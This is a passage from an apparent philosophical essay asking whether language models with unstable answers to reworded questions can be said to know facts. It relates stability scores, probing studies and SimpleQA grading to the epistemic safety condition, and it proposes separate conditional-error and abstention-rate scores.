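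These results support Faghih and colleagues' explanation only indirectly, because rewording was not what made recall fail. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests of whether models did better with phrasing close to the source than with natural phrasing, and found no significant difference. The tests compare overall performance, so individual answers may still have changed. But the failures that Calderon and colleagues document involve missing context, rarity and the direction of the question.

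Calderon and colleagues compare a fact that a model has encoded but can't recall to a word on the tip of the tongue. We ordinarily say people in that state know the word, but Calderon and colleagues don't call such facts known. Their definition still allows a good deal of instability. A model that gets five of eight replies right on each of the four questions counts as knowing the fact, although 12 of its 32 replies are false.

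### Answers that a model never gives

If stored information counts as knowledge, a model might know an answer that it never gives in any wording. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) report apparent cases of this. They asked three small open models about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question.

They then scored the candidate answers in two ways. The external scores are probabilities observable in the model's output, such as how likely the model is to produce an answer or to call it true. The internal score comes from a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer is correct. For each question and each score, they paired every correct candidate with every incorrect one. They defined the model's knowledge of the answer as the share of pairs in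 which the correct candidate scored higher.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW also makes an engine called the B58. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012. Pairing each of the two correct candidate answers with each of the four incorrect ones makes eight pairs. The model's probability of producing each answer was higher for the correct one in three pairs, while the probe ranked the correct one higher in all eight.

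On average across the models, the probe measured 40 percent more knowledge than the best external score, with 57 percent more for Gemma but only 14 percent more for Llama. On 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. If these are cases of knowledge, even a model that always answers "Sydney" might know that the capital of Australia is Canberra. Many who think that knowledge survives some instability would be reluctant to accept that conclusion.

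The same data also show how misleading one correct reply can be. Choosing a correct answer whenever one appeared among the thousand would have given 44.3 percent accuracy, while choosing the answer the probe scored highest gave 23.7 percent. So on nearly half of the questions that a model got right at least once, the probe scored a wrong answer highest. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model may have been guessing on these questions. Any-wording accuracy has the same problem, although ten wordings leave far less room for luck than a thousand attempts.

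The probe may not detect knowledge at all. It learns from examples researchers have already marked as right or wrong, so it might only learn what correct answers tend to look like. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that when models generate their own answers, a baseline using ten features of the visible text matches or outperforms such probes. Gekhman and colleagues compared their probe with probabilities but not with such a baseline, so their 40 percent figure may be too high.

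The same paper describes a task in which the wording gives no clue to the answer. An ant moves on a grid, and the model has to judge whether a statement about where it ends up is true. On short paths, which the model could partly work out, a probe scored 0.70 and a measure based on the model's output scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. On long paths, the probe found almost nothing. A model can therefore hold some information that its output doesn't show, at least in tasks like this one.

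Two other studies offer some further support on factual questions. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tested probes on questions that one model got right and another got wrong. For factual questions, but not for mathematics, probes of a model's own activity predicted whether its answer would be correct better than probes of the other model's activity did. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found that probes picked the correct option more often than the models did. But none of these results shows how a model behaves when a question is reworded. Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge over all paraphrases of a question but, because of the computation required, tested only one wording of each.

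### Whether stored information is knowledge

A printed encyclopedia stores the capital of Australia without knowing it, so stored information must meet some further condition to count as knowledge. Researchers have often used a very weak condition. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, trace the usual practice to a 2019 test in which a model completed sentences such as "The capital of Germany is". Under that approach, a model that completes one version of the sentence correctly counts as knowing the fact, even if it gives a different city for another version.

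Fierro and colleagues set a much stricter standard, based on the philosopher Crispin Sartwell's view that knowledge is true belief. Sartwell requires beliefs to be coherent, so in their version a model knows a proposition only if four conditions hold.

- The proposition is true.
- The model is highly confident of it, compared with the alternatives.
- The model also believes everything that follows from it.
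- The model believes nothing that implies it is false.

To illustrate this, they asked Llama 3 8B whether platypuses are mammals. It answered that platypuses are mammals, that they have fur, that they lay eggs, and that mammals don't lay eggs. The last two answers together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so by this standard the model doesn't know that they are.

This seems too strict. Many people who know that platypuses are mammals would also say that mammals don't lay eggs, and nobody believes everything that follows from what they believe. Fierro and colleagues also offer a looser definition, based on J. L. Austin's work, on which a belief needs to fit only with relevant propositions, and only probably. By that definition, Llama knows that platypuses are mammals, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is nearly always true. If knowledge can survive one false belief about mammals in general,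 it is hard to see why a single odd answer to a reworded question should always rule it out.

The comparison with forgetting also has limits. Someone with a word on the tip of her tongue usually knows that she is stuck and says so. A model that answers "Sydney" to two wordings of the question has asserted something false, and it looks more like a person who has picked up both the right answer and a wrong one. We might say that such a person half knows the answer, or knows it when she stops to think. So the retrieval argument is more convincing when the model abstains than when it gives a false answer.

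How the model arrives at its correct answers may matter most. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 philosophers, computer scientists and others about definitions of knowledge. The definition that philosophers liked best, with 62 percent agreeing, treats knowledge as a matter of intellectual virtue: a belief must be true because the believer was aiming at the truth, rather than by accident. Fierro and colleagues suggest that researchers might apply this definition to models by looking inside them to distinguish the processes that recall a fact from those that guess. A model that recalls "Canberra" would then have a good claim to know the answer even if its recall sometimes fails, while a model that luckily guesses it from among five cities would not, whatever its stability score.

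### Knowledge that could easily have been error

Someone who accepts the retrieval argument can still think that knowledge requires safety, as long as the wrong answers come from a process other than recall. A few philosophers deny that knowledge requires safety. They describe people who seem to know something although they could easily have been wrong.

The best-known example comes from Juan Comesaña's *Unsafe Knowledge* (2005). Andy is giving a Halloween party at his house, which is hard to find, so he hires Judy to stand at a crossroads and tell guests that the party is down the left road. Andy doesn't want Michael to come. He tells Judy that if she sees Michael, she should give him the same directions and then phone Andy at once, so that Andy can move the party to Adam's house, down the right road. One guest, who doesn't know about this plan, seriously considers going disguised as Michael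 but decides against it at the last moment. Judy tells him that the party is down the left road, and he believes her.

Comesaña thinks that the guest knows where the party is. The guest asked Judy, whose job was to tell him, and she told him the truth. But if he had worn the disguise, as he very nearly did, Judy would have said the same thing and Andy would have moved the party, so the guest's belief would have been the same but false. If he does know, safety is not necessary for knowledge.

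Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh had already published two such cases in *Luminosity and the Safety of Knowledge* (2004). In one, a man drinks a glass of pure water and believes it is pure. The woman next to him has just won the lottery, and if she had lost, as she nearly did, she would have put a tasteless poison in his glass. In the other, a volunteer in a psychology experiment drinks plain orange juice, sees seven flashes of light and correctly remembers seven. She could easily have been assigned to another group, whose juice contained a drug that disrupts memory. She would then have seen six flashes and remembered seven.

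Tomas Bogardus's case, in *Knowledge Under Threat* (2014), is closer to Russell's broken clock. A man reads the time from an extremely accurate clock. Somebody has left radioactive material nearby that could decay at any moment and freeze the display. It hasn't decayed yet, so the clock still works perfectly and the man reads the right time.

In each case the source of the belief works properly, although it or its surroundings could easily have been different. An opponent of the safety condition can also explain why Russell's woman doesn't know the time. Her clock had actually stopped, whereas Bogardus's clock was working but could easily have stopped.

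### How defenders of safety reply

One reply is that the cases of error are not close enough to count, because the guest had decided against the disguise before he met Judy. By then there was no danger that she would take him for Michael. But a case can be close even if it diverged from the actual one some time ago, as the white shoes under red lamps show. Comesaña can also make the divergence as recent as he likes by having the guest take off the mask a minute before he reaches the crossroads. Pritchard's more tolerant version of safety might help if the guest had only considered the disguise, but it helps less if he had put the mask on.

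Another reply is that the false belief would have had a different basis. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson holds that drinking pure water and drinking secretly poisoned water give a person different bases for believing that the water is pure. He thinks the same of remembering flashes after plain juice and after drugged juice. The drinker and the volunteer could not tell the difference, but Williamson and Pritchard both deny that people must be able to tell which basis they are using. Pritchard's reason is that people are often mistaken about how they came to believe something.

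This works well for the drugged volunteer, because remembering under the influence of a drug seems to be a different process. It is harder to apply to the party, because the guest would have asked Judy and trusted her answer with or without the disguise. A defender could say that directions meant for Michael are a different basis from directions meant for an ordinary guest. But then someone could also say that reading a stopped clock at noon is a different basis from reading it at five to twelve, and the belief of the woman at the broken clock would count as safe.

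Williamson could also argue that if the guest clearly knows, that is a reason to think the case with the disguise is not relevantly close. This reasoning protects the safety condition from counterexamples, but the condition can then no longer help decide disputed cases.

Finally, a defender of safety can deny that the guest knows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case in which Jones looks at a real barn that happens to stand among fake ones. Many people would deny that Jones knows it is a barn, although he sees it clearly. Like Jones, the guest was right but could easily have been wrong. However, the fake barns are really there, whereas Andy's trap would have sprung only if the guest had done something he didn't do. Intuitions vary on whether that difference matters, so the party case does not decisively refute safety.

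### A model that was nearly wrong

These cases don't yet show that a model with unstable answers can know anything. In each of them, the person's belief would have stayed the same even if the facts had been different. Judy would have said "left" whatever the guest was wearing, so a test that recorded only her replies would have given her a perfect stability score. By contrast, rewording a question about the capital of Australia may change a model's answer while the fact stays the same.

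A small change to the orange juice experiment makes it fit. Suppose every group sees seven flashes, but people who take the drug remember six. The volunteer who drank plain juice remembers seven. She could easily have given a wrong answer to the same question, yet it seems clear she knows how many flashes she saw. Now suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Canberra", but it would have answered "Sydney" if she had used the wording she first had in mind.

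If Comesaña and the others are right, the near miss doesn't by itself prevent the model from knowing the answer. Something else must then separate knowledge from a lucky guess, most obviously whether the model recalled the answer. If their opponents are right that the wrong answer was not close, or had a different basis, the model's answer was safe, and its stability score is low because of a case that is irrelevant to safety. The model lacks knowledge only if the other wording is a close case, the model would have answered it on the same basis, and such errors defeat knowledge.

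A low stability score therefore can't show on its own that a model lacks knowledge. It is still a reason for doubt, especially for a user who can't tell whether the answer came from recall or from a guess. Going further would require knowing whether rewording a question causes a different process to produce the answer, as the drug does, or whether the same process produces it but goes wrong.

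## The view that rewording a question does not test safety

On both views so far, a wrong answer to another wording is a near miss, though they differ on what it shows. On a third view, it is not the kind of near miss that matters for the safety condition. The woman at the broken clock lacks knowledge because the time could easily have been different while her belief stayed the same. When researchers reword a question, the fact stays the same and the answer may change.

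No philosopher seems to have raised this objection to stability scores in particular, though most of its parts are familiar from the literature on safety.

### When only the wording changes

Suppose a model answers "Canberra" when a user asks for the capital of Australia. Let p be the proposition that Canberra is the capital. Under proposition safety, the model's belief is safe if the following holds for every close case w:

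If the model believes p in w on the same basis as in the actual case, then p is true in w.

Now consider only the close cases that differ from the actual one in how the user words the question.

1. Rewording a question does not move a capital, so p is true in all these cases.
2. An "if … then" statement of this kind fails only when its first part is true and its second part false. Here the second part is always true, so the statement holds in every case, whatever the model answers.
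3. Therefore no reworded case can make the belief unsafe.

Ordinary examples support this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who sees a car coming down the road and believes that a car is coming. She could easily have looked at a squirrel instead and formed no belief about the car, but that doesn't make her actual belief any less safe. Similarly, a model that would have answered "Sydney" would have had the false belief that Sydney is the capital, and proposition safety ignores that belief because it differs from the belief that Canberra is the capital.

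With the model that answers "Canberra" to one wording and "Sydney" to nine, the answer passes if the user happens to choose the wording that gets "Canberra", just as it would if all ten replies were "Canberra". With any other wording the answer fails, because a safe belief must also be true in the actual case. As far as rewording goes, then, an answer passes exactly when it is true, and the other nine replies add nothing to what a researcher learns by marking the first. The only exceptions are questions whose answers depend on their own wording, such as how many words the question contains.

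An unsafe belief can also get a perfect score, since the woman at the broken clock will say noon however anyone words the question. Stability and proposition safety can therefore each occur without the other.

### Why philosophers widened the condition

A defender of stability scores can reply that proposition safety is the wrong version of the condition. Many philosophers had already concluded this for reasons unrelated to language models. Brian Ball's *Knowledge, Safety, and Questions* describes a mathematician who thinks a coin is an oracle. She decides to believe Fermat's Last Theorem if the coin lands heads, and it does. She doesn't know the theorem. But a theorem is a necessary truth, one that could not have been false, so there is no close case in which she believes it falsely. Proposition safety therefore can't explain why she lacks knowledge.

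Pritchard at first dealt with this by limiting his theory to facts that could have been otherwise. Hirvelä (2019), in *Global Safety*, replies that some of those facts cause the same trouble. He uses an example from the philosopher John Greco, in which Fred, who is colour-blind, looks at a frog and believes it is green. All the frogs in the area are green because of how they evolved, and no frog of another colour could easily have got there. Fred's belief is therefore true in every close case, although he can't tell one colour from another. The capital of Australia is a similar fact. The country could have chosen a different city, but no case in which it did is close today, so even a model that had picked "Canberra" at random would satisfy proposition safety.

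Hirvelä also uses the nature of luck to argue for a wider condition. Suppose a football team wins 2–0 but would, in most close cases, have won by more. Its fans are not lucky that the match ended 2–0, even though the score could easily have been different, because the likely alternatives were at least as good for them. Whether an outcome is lucky therefore depends partly on what would have happened instead. The mathematician was lucky because she would have believed something false if her coin had landed tails.

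The wider versions differ over which other beliefs count. Zhao, in *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety*, compares several of them.

- Pritchard's later version counts every belief that the person forms on the same basis in a close case.
- Williamson's version counts beliefs in "close" propositions on close bases.
- Hirvelä's version counts beliefs that belong to the same inquiry and come from the same reliable ability.

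Ball proposes that a belief is safe if the person could not easily have believed a false answer to the same question. Answer safety combines this with the usual requirement that the basis of the belief stay the same.

The nine "Sydney" replies can count against "Canberra" on any of these versions. A defender of stability scores should therefore say that the scores concern answer safety, to which the derivation above does not apply. This is a good reply, but it means that a stability score can measure answer safety at most, and that the problems of the wider condition also apply to the scores.

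### Which question counts as the same

Ball first considers a narrow version, which requires that the person could not easily have had a false belief about whether p. The mathematician, who would have rejected the theorem if the coin had landed tails, fails this test. But consider Sam, whose broken calculator labels every number prime. He enters a number at random and believes the result, which happens to be correct. He could not easily have come to believe that this number is not prime, so he passes the test, although he obviously doesn't know that it is prime.

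Ball suggests that the relevant question may be the broader one of which numbers are prime. Sam could easily have answered that question falsely, because he could have entered a different number. More generally, the relevant question would be the one that the belief most saliently answers, though Ball admits that this does not tell us exactly which question that is.

A language model could behave like Sam's calculator. Suppose it says yes whenever a user asks whether some city is the capital of Australia. A researcher who asks in ten wordings whether Canberra is the capital will get ten correct answers and record a perfect score. Asking about Sydney or Melbourne would reveal the problem, but those questions are not rewordings of the first. A test that asks which city is the capital avoids this problem because the model has to name the city.

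With open questions of that sort, the relevant question is often easier to identify for a model than for a person, because a chatbot's user has usually typed it. For people, Hirvelä offers only rough guidelines for working out what someone is trying to find out, such as considering her practical interests.

### Errors that seem irrelevant

Widening the condition can make it count too many errors. In another of Hirvelä's examples, Sofia points at an apple in a bowl and believes that it is an apple. All the other fruit in the bowl is plastic, and she could easily have pointed at a fake orange. Hirvelä concludes that she doesn't know that she is pointing at an apple. But she surely knows that there is a bowl on the table. If the condition counted every mistake she might make by looking, her possible mistakes about the fruit would mean that she doesn't know this either. Counting only answers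 to the same question solves this problem, because what is in the bowl is a different question from whether there is a bowl.

The line between one question and another is sometimes less clear. Bernecker (2020), in *Against global method safety*, argues that someone can know a rough fact even though a more precise belief would be unsafe. Zhao discusses Bernecker's example of Mia, who asks a customer in a soccer bar about the result of a match. The customer knows that it was a tie and tells her so. He could easily have told her the exact score instead, and the fans in the bar are often wrong about scores. Mia could therefore easily have formed the false belief that the score was 1–1, but she still seems to know that the match was a tie.

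Zhao points out that a safety theorist can treat these as answers to different questions, since "it was a tie" doesn't give the exact score. However, Mia asked about the result, and either reply would have answered her. The theorist needs a reason for choosing the narrower question, other than that it gives the right verdict.

The same difficulty arises with the birth dates that Jacomy and Borra collected. The standard deviation of a model's dates for one person averaged 296 days for GPT-4 and about 46 years for a small version of Llama 2. Suppose a model gives several different dates for a singer, all in the correct year. Its answers about her exact date of birth are unstable, but it may well know her birth year. The consistency score treats every date as a separate answer, which is reasonable if the user wants the exact date but too strict if the user only wants the singer's approximate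 age.

Zhao's main objection is that no choice of relevant beliefs gives the right verdict in both of two similar cases. In one, Roger asks his friend Novak, who works for MI6, whether the service secretly keeps human brains in vats and feeds them artificial experiences. Novak wrongly believes that it does. To keep this from Roger, he says that it doesn't. Roger believes him, and his belief is true only because Novak lied about something he was mistaken about. Zhao concludes that Roger was lucky and doesn't know. But Roger's belief could not easily have been false, since nobody has the technology. Novak is also reliable on every other subject. Roger's belief therefore counts as unsafe only if the relevant beliefs include another that he could easily have got wrong, such as the belief that Novak means what he says.

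In the other case, which Zhao adapts from Jennifer Lackey, a creationist teacher consults reliable sources and tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Her school requires her to pretend to believe it. Most philosophers think the pupils now know this fact about evolution. But they too could easily have believed, falsely, that their teacher meant what she said. If such a mistake counts against the safety of a belief, the pupils' belief about evolution is unsafe, and if it doesn't, Roger's belief is safe.

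Answer safety does not count the mistake, because what an informant believes is a different question from whether the information is true. It therefore gives the right result for the pupils but implies that Roger's belief is safe. Philosophers who treat safety as only one requirement for knowledge can accept this and look for another reason why Roger doesn't know. But if Zhao is right that Roger was lucky, answer safety does not rule out every kind of epistemic luck. Even a perfect measure of answer safety would then fall short of what Jacomy and Borra claim for perfect consistency.

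### How broadly to describe the basis

Even when two wordings ask the same question, a wrong answer to one counts against the safety of the model's answer to the other only if the model gave both answers on the same basis. Whether it did often depends on how finely one distinguishes between bases, as with the pencil seen from across the room. Philosophers call this the generality problem.

The narrowest description of an answer's basis is the processing of one exact string of words, so no other wording shares that basis. On this description, every true answer given with random sampling off is safe, even if the model answers differently when the question is reworded.

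An example that Hirvelä adapts from Alvin Goldman suggests that this description is too narrow. Tom has a box of thermometers, only one of which works. He picks one at random, happens to get the working one, and correctly concludes that his temperature is 38.2 °C. He doesn't know his temperature, because he could easily have picked a broken one. Yet if his basis is using that particular thermometer, he could not easily have gone wrong. The model that answers "Canberra" to only one wording in ten seems to be in a similar position when it happens to receive that wording. The model doesn't choose the wording, but that makes little difference, since Tom would know no more if a nurse had picked the thermometer for him.

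The broadest description of the basis is answering from the trained network. Under Pritchard's later version of safety, a false answer about an obscure painter could then show that the model doesn't know the capital of Australia. Every model makes some mistakes like this, so no model would know anything. Answer safety avoids this result even with a very broad basis, because a false answer about a painter isn't an answer to the question about the capital. Hirvelä similarly argues that which errors matter depends on the subject of the inquiry as well as the basis.

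A broad basis limited to one question is probably the best option for someone who thinks that stability scores measure safety, but it covers more than rewordings of that question. The same network might answer "Sydney" after a user had insisted for several messages that the government had moved, or in a language that rarely appears in its training data. Whether those errors matter depends on whether such circumstances are close, and polite English paraphrases don't test the network in those circumstances.

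An intermediate option is to describe the basis by the process inside the model, so that recalling a fact and guessing it are different bases. This fits the case of the drugged orange juice. But researchers can't identify the process from the replies alone, so they would have to look inside the model to tell whether a low score was evidence of an unsafe answer.

Hirvelä's account of reliable methods suggests a more practical option. On this account, two beliefs come from the same reliable method only if they meet three conditions:

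- they come from the same faculty, such as vision or memory
- the methods behind them are equally reliable about the same range of subjects in the same range of circumstances
- each belief arises in circumstances where the method behind the other is reliable

This explains how Oscar can know that a dachshund is a dog even though he would also take a wolf for a dog. His ability to recognise dogs is reliable when he looks at dachshunds but not when he looks at wolves, so his possible mistake about a wolf does not count against his knowledge that the dachshund is a dog.

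Researchers could apply the account to language models by comparing a model's accuracy on different types of wording over many questions. If a model named 99 percent of capitals correctly in plain wordings but only 60 percent in garbled ones, a mistake in a garbled wording would not count against its plain answers, whereas it would if the model scored 99 percent with both. Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's average accuracy on SimpleQA hardly changed when they paraphrased the questions, which suggests that ordinary paraphrases may often share a basis. But that accuracy was below 40 percent, which is not reliable by any normal standard, so the account would apply better to easier questions.

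This option counts against the claim that rewording is never relevant to safety. It doesn't solve the generality problem, because someone must still decide how to group the wordings. A critic who grouped them finely enough could put every failure in its own group. But requiring the groups to predict accuracy on many other questions would make it harder to explain away a single bad answer.

### What researchers leave unchanged

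Even if other wordings are close cases, they are only one kind. A test that varies only the wording leaves at least five other things unchanged: the fact itself, the training data, the training run, the random sampling and the conversation before the question. Answer safety also covers errors that would result from a change in any of these, provided that the change could easily have happened and the basis of the answer would have been the same.

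Some facts could more easily have been different than others. A few votes might have changed the result of an election, whereas Australia's capital is settled. When a fact could easily have been different, safety depends on whether the model's answer would have changed with it. If Steve Jobs had been born a day later, his biographers would presumably have written that date, and GPT-4 would have learned it. Asking for his birth date in thirty-two different wordings doesn't test whether GPT-4's answer would have changed in this way.

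The training data could also have been different. Somebody might have introduced a mistake into an encyclopedia page the day before a company copied it. Training also involves chance, for example in the order in which the model processes the texts. If the basis is answering from this particular network, a network trained differently has a different basis, and its errors are irrelevant. If the basis includes how the model learned the fact, those errors may count. Including the learning is plausible, because we would doubt that a reader knew a date if she had taken it from the only copy of a book that didn't misprint it.

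To test this directly, researchers could train several copies of a small model, changing the order of the texts or altering a few pages, and ask each copy the same question. The link between fame and consistency offers some indirect evidence. A famous person's birth date appears on many pages, so a misprint on one of them would probably not change what the model learned. If stable answers tend to concern facts that many texts repeat, a high stability score may be a sign that an answer is safe from small changes in the training data, even though the test did not vary that data.

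Random sampling is much easier to vary. Turning it off means that the program and the question fully determine the reply, but it does not guarantee that the answer is safe, because a user could easily have asked the same question with sampling on. Williamson likewise denies that determinism guarantees safety for people. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he compares people in a deterministic world to a ball balanced on the tip of a cone. Even if the laws of nature and the ball's exact position guarantee that it will stay there, it is not safe from falling, because its position could easily have been slightly different.

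Turning sampling off can also hide how close a model came to giving the wrong answer. Suppose a model assigns "Canberra" a probability of 51 percent and "Sydney" 49 percent in each of ten wordings of a question. It gets a perfect score with sampling off, because it always gives the likelier answer. With sampling on, it would answer all ten correctly only about once in 840 tests.

Pritchard (2026) argues in *Generative AI is untrustworthy* that a parachute that opens 99 percent of the time may still be unsafe, if a design flaw means that it nearly fails to open every time. He thinks that generative AI is likewise an unsafe source of information, however often it is right, so trusting it is not a route to knowledge. Since Pritchard denies that these systems have beliefs, his conclusion is about what their users know. But his distinction between how often something fails and how close it comes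 to failing also applies to stability scores. They measure how far the answers agree, or in some versions how many are correct, but not how close the model came to answering differently. A defender of the scores could reply that an answer that is nearly wrong should become wrong under some small change. That is plausible, but the change need not be a change of wording, as the 51 percent example shows.

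The conversation before the question is also easy to vary. Wu and colleagues added neutral sentences to it, left sampling on, and collected 30 replies with the added sentences and 30 without. They compared this method with two simpler ones, repeating the same question and paraphrasing it. The table shows each method's AUROC for separating correct answers from errors, averaged over 16 models.

| Task | Repetition | Paraphrase | Added sentences |
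|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| High-school statistics | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |
| Facts in long answers | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
| Programming | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
| SimpleQA | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |

Paraphrasing came last on all six tasks, though only slightly behind repetition. Cox and colleagues, by contrast, found that paraphrasing usually worked better than repetition. The two groups used different models and mostly different questions, so it is hard to say which finding is more typical. Added sentences may also have done better partly because of how Wu and colleagues measured the change in the replies, though they report that most of the pattern remained with a simpler measure. Even so, their results give no reason to think that wording is the most revealing thing to vary.

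When Wu and colleagues write that each prompt corresponds to one "world", they use the word as logicians do, for a way of assigning true or false to the statements in a model's store of information. They treat the model as a mixture of such assignments and ask how strongly the mixture supports an answer. If every assignment made Sydney the capital of Australia, "Sydney" would have complete support. The safety condition concerns situations that could really have come about, and Sydney is not the capital in any of the close ones, so measuring support for an answer does not directly test safety.

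Whiting (2020), in *Knowledge, justification, and (a sort of) safe belief*, defines a different notion of safety in terms of epistemically possible worlds, which are roughly the ways things might be for all someone knows. A stability test might measure something like that. But Whiting offers the notion as a complement to ordinary safety, so a researcher who measured it would still have to find out whether the answer could easily have been wrong in the ordinary sense.

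## Changes to a false answer, to no answer and to other correct words

If answer safety is the right version of the condition, ordinary paraphrases are close cases, and a model answers them all on the same basis, then a changed answer to a reworded question can count against the model's original answer. Whether it does depends on what the new answer is, which agreement scores don't take into account.

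### What each kind of change shows

For a model that has correctly answered "Canberra", answer safety requires the following of every close case w:

If the model gives any answer to the same question in w on the same basis, that answer is true in w.

If the model says "Sydney" in w, it gives a false answer, so the condition fails. Two replies of "Sydney" in ten wordings are two close errors, which may or may not be enough to defeat knowledge.

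If the model says "I don't know" in w, it gives no answer, so the "if" part is false and the condition holds. Similarly, a witness who saw a red car leave a robbery might tell the court that it was red, but if the lawyer had asked more sternly, she would have lost her nerve and said she wasn't sure. She could not easily have been wrong, even though she could easily have failed to answer.

Abstentions can still count against knowledge, because knowing something also requires believing it. If the witness would have said "I'm not sure" to nine lawyers out of ten, we might wonder whether she believes the car was red. She may believe it only weakly, or she may have said "red" as a guess, without believing it. Or she may believe it firmly but be easily flustered. We can't use safety to choose between these explanations, since none of them involves a false belief.

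A grader that compares meanings counts "Canberra" and "the city of Canberra" as the same answer. Answer safety is even more lenient, because it requires only that all the answers be true, even if they differ. A model asked to name any Australian city might say "Perth" in response to one wording and "Hobart" in response to another. Both answers are correct, but a score that gave each city its own label would rate the model as unstable. *Measuring short-form factuality* (2024) reports that each SimpleQA question was written to have a single indisputable answer, so this problem should seldom arise on that benchmark.

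A correct answer can also come with a false addition, as in "Canberra, which lies on the coast". The grading instructions in *Cortex* (2026), a paper on building new information into a model's parameters, count such a reply as incorrect. That is sensible if the aim is to test whether users can trust the whole reply. But under answer safety, the mistake about the coast doesn't count against the answer "Canberra", because where the city lies is a different question from whether it is the capital.

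### Replies that are harder to classify

Many replies are neither plain answers nor plain abstentions. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* gives the benchmark's rules for grading them. A reply is correct if it fully contains the true answer and doesn't contradict it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the true answer in any way, even with a hedge. It is "not attempted" if it neither fully gives the true answer nor contradicts it. Faghih and colleagues used the official SimpleQA grading instructions, so these rules affect what their figures mean.

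Suppose we ask a model in what year Canberra got its name, and the correct answer is 1913. The table lists several replies, the label each would probably get under the SimpleQA rules, and how each bears on safety.

| Reply | SimpleQA label | Bearing on safety |
|---|---|---|
| "The 1910s" | Not attempted | True, so no error |
| "1913 or 1914, I'm not sure which" | Not attempted | True, so no error |
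| "It may have been 1927" | Incorrect | Probably no belief about the year |
| "I don't know, but my guess is 1927" | Incorrect | Probably no belief about the year |
| "1927, though I'm not certain" | Incorrect | A false belief, held with some doubt |
| "I'm not allowed to discuss that" | Not attempted | No error, and no sign of a weak belief |

"The 1910s" is vague but true, so it can't be a close error. It suggests that the model could not produce the exact year in response to that wording, and in this respect it resembles an abstention. For a user who only wants the decade, it is a complete answer. *Composition Collapse* (2026), a study of whether models can combine facts that they answer stably, marks a reply as incorrect if it gives only the year when the question asks for the month and year. It also marks abstentions on real-world facts as incorrect. Under these rules, a model that twice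 says "the 1910s" scores no better than one that twice says "1927". This may be reasonable for measuring accuracy, but it means the results can't be used to judge safety.

The answer "1913 or 1914" is also true, since the year was one of the two. Under the grading instructions in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version of the benchmark, a hedged list of candidates counts as not attempted unless the model commits to one. This rule fits the safety condition well.

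Hedged false answers are harder to classify. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) includes a grading prompt for SimpleQA under which a false statement is incorrect whether it begins with "it is possible that" or "although i'm not sure, i think". But someone who says that it may have been 1927 hasn't said that it was, and she might think 1913 more likely. If she says "1927, though I'm not certain", she has given an answer and expressed a doubt about it. She seems to have a false belief, though not a firm one, so her reply should count as an error. It would be odd to insist that she believed her answer if she had said she didn't know and was only guessing.

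Doubtful answers should be held to the same standard whether they are true or false. Knowledge normally requires more confidence than a doubtful belief has, so a researcher might decide not to count "1927, though I'm not certain" as an error. That researcher should then not count the correct answer, "1913, though I'm not certain", as knowledge. The SimpleQA rules treat true and false answers alike here. One example of a correct reply in *SimpleQA Verified* names Barack Obama's daughters but adds that the speaker isn't sure and would have to check.

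A refusal on policy grounds is the weakest evidence of what a model believes. A model that declines to give a private person's date of birth may still have stored the date. Refusals should therefore have their own label, but they often share one with other replies. In *Cortex* the label for non-answers covers admissions of ignorance, refusals and vague replies. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* it also covers any reply that the grading program failed to grade properly. A high share of "not attempted" replies therefore doesn't always mean that a model often had no belief.

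### An error score that leaves out abstentions

If false answers count against safety and abstentions don't, a score should compare false answers only with correct ones. Let C, F and A be the numbers of correct answers, false answers and abstentions across the wordings of one question.

- Conditional error = F ÷ (C + F)
- Abstention rate = A ÷ (C + F + A)

If a model replies "Canberra" eight times and "I don't know" twice, its conditional error is 0 ÷ 8 = 0. If the other two replies are "Sydney" instead, its conditional error is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2. Each of the earlier scores is the same for both patterns. The model that always answers "Sydney" has a conditional error of 1, the worst possible, although its answers are perfectly consistent.

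The score's weakness is that a model can do well on it by hardly ever answering. If a model says "Canberra" once and "I don't know" nine times, its conditional error is 0 ÷ 1 = 0, the same as if it had said "Canberra" ten times. But a single correct answer is very little evidence. Even if the wordings were a random sample of close cases, one correct answer would be compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with an error rate of up to 95 percent among the model's answers. Eight correct answers out of eight would still allow an error rate of up to about 31 percent. If the model always abstains, the score is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined.

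For this reason, a researcher should always report the abstention rate beside the conditional error. A researcher could instead combine them into one measure, such as the F1 score in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of tests of factual accuracy. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of all replies that are correct and the share of attempted replies that are correct. The leaderboard applies F1 across many questions, but it is equally easy to compute across different wordings of one question.

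| Replies to ten wordings | Conditional error | Abstention rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight correct, two abstentions | 0 | 0.2 | 0.89 |
| Eight correct, two false | 0.2 | 0 | 0.80 |
| One correct, nine abstentions | 0 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Five correct, five abstentions | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Six correct, two false, two abstentions | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.67 |

F1 is suitably low for the model that answers only once. But it is 0.67 for a model that was never wrong and also for one that was wrong twice, so it can't show whether there were any close errors. Two separate numbers are less convenient, but they distinguish two things that matter to knowledge in different ways.

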